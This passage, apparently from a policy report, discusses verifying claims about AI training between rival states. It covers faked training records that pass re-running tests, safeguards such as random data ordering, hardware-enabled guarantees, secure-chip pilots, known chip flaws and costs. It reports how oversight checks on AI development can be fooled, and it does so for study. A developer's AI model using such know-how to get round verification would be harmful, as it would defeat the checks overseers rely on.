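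None of this has been tested against a determined state. According to *SciCheck*, researchers have shown that a cheat can fake training records that pass the original version of the re-running test for less than honest training would cost. Baker and colleagues list further tests that would make this harder, but do not know which combination would be enough. One of the stronger safeguards requires the operator to use its training data in a verifiably random order. This safeguard does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces new data as it trains.

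Using the records to answer narrower questions may be easier than using them to tell whether a method is new. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the records could show whether a developer had used reinforcement learning at all. It calls checking more complicated claims, such as that a model was trained to follow a particular set of written principles, an open problem, especially if the records must stay private.

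The hardware is further behind. Some AI chips can already run an agreed program on data that neither party can read, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in related security technology from Intel and AMD, and Baker and colleagues expect the features in current AI chips to be too weak for verification between rival states. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading family of secure devices, and $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for such hardware more broadly. Scher and Thiergart think one version of these devices could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They suggest that governments could meanwhile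 make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access, but inspectors might then learn the methods they came to check.
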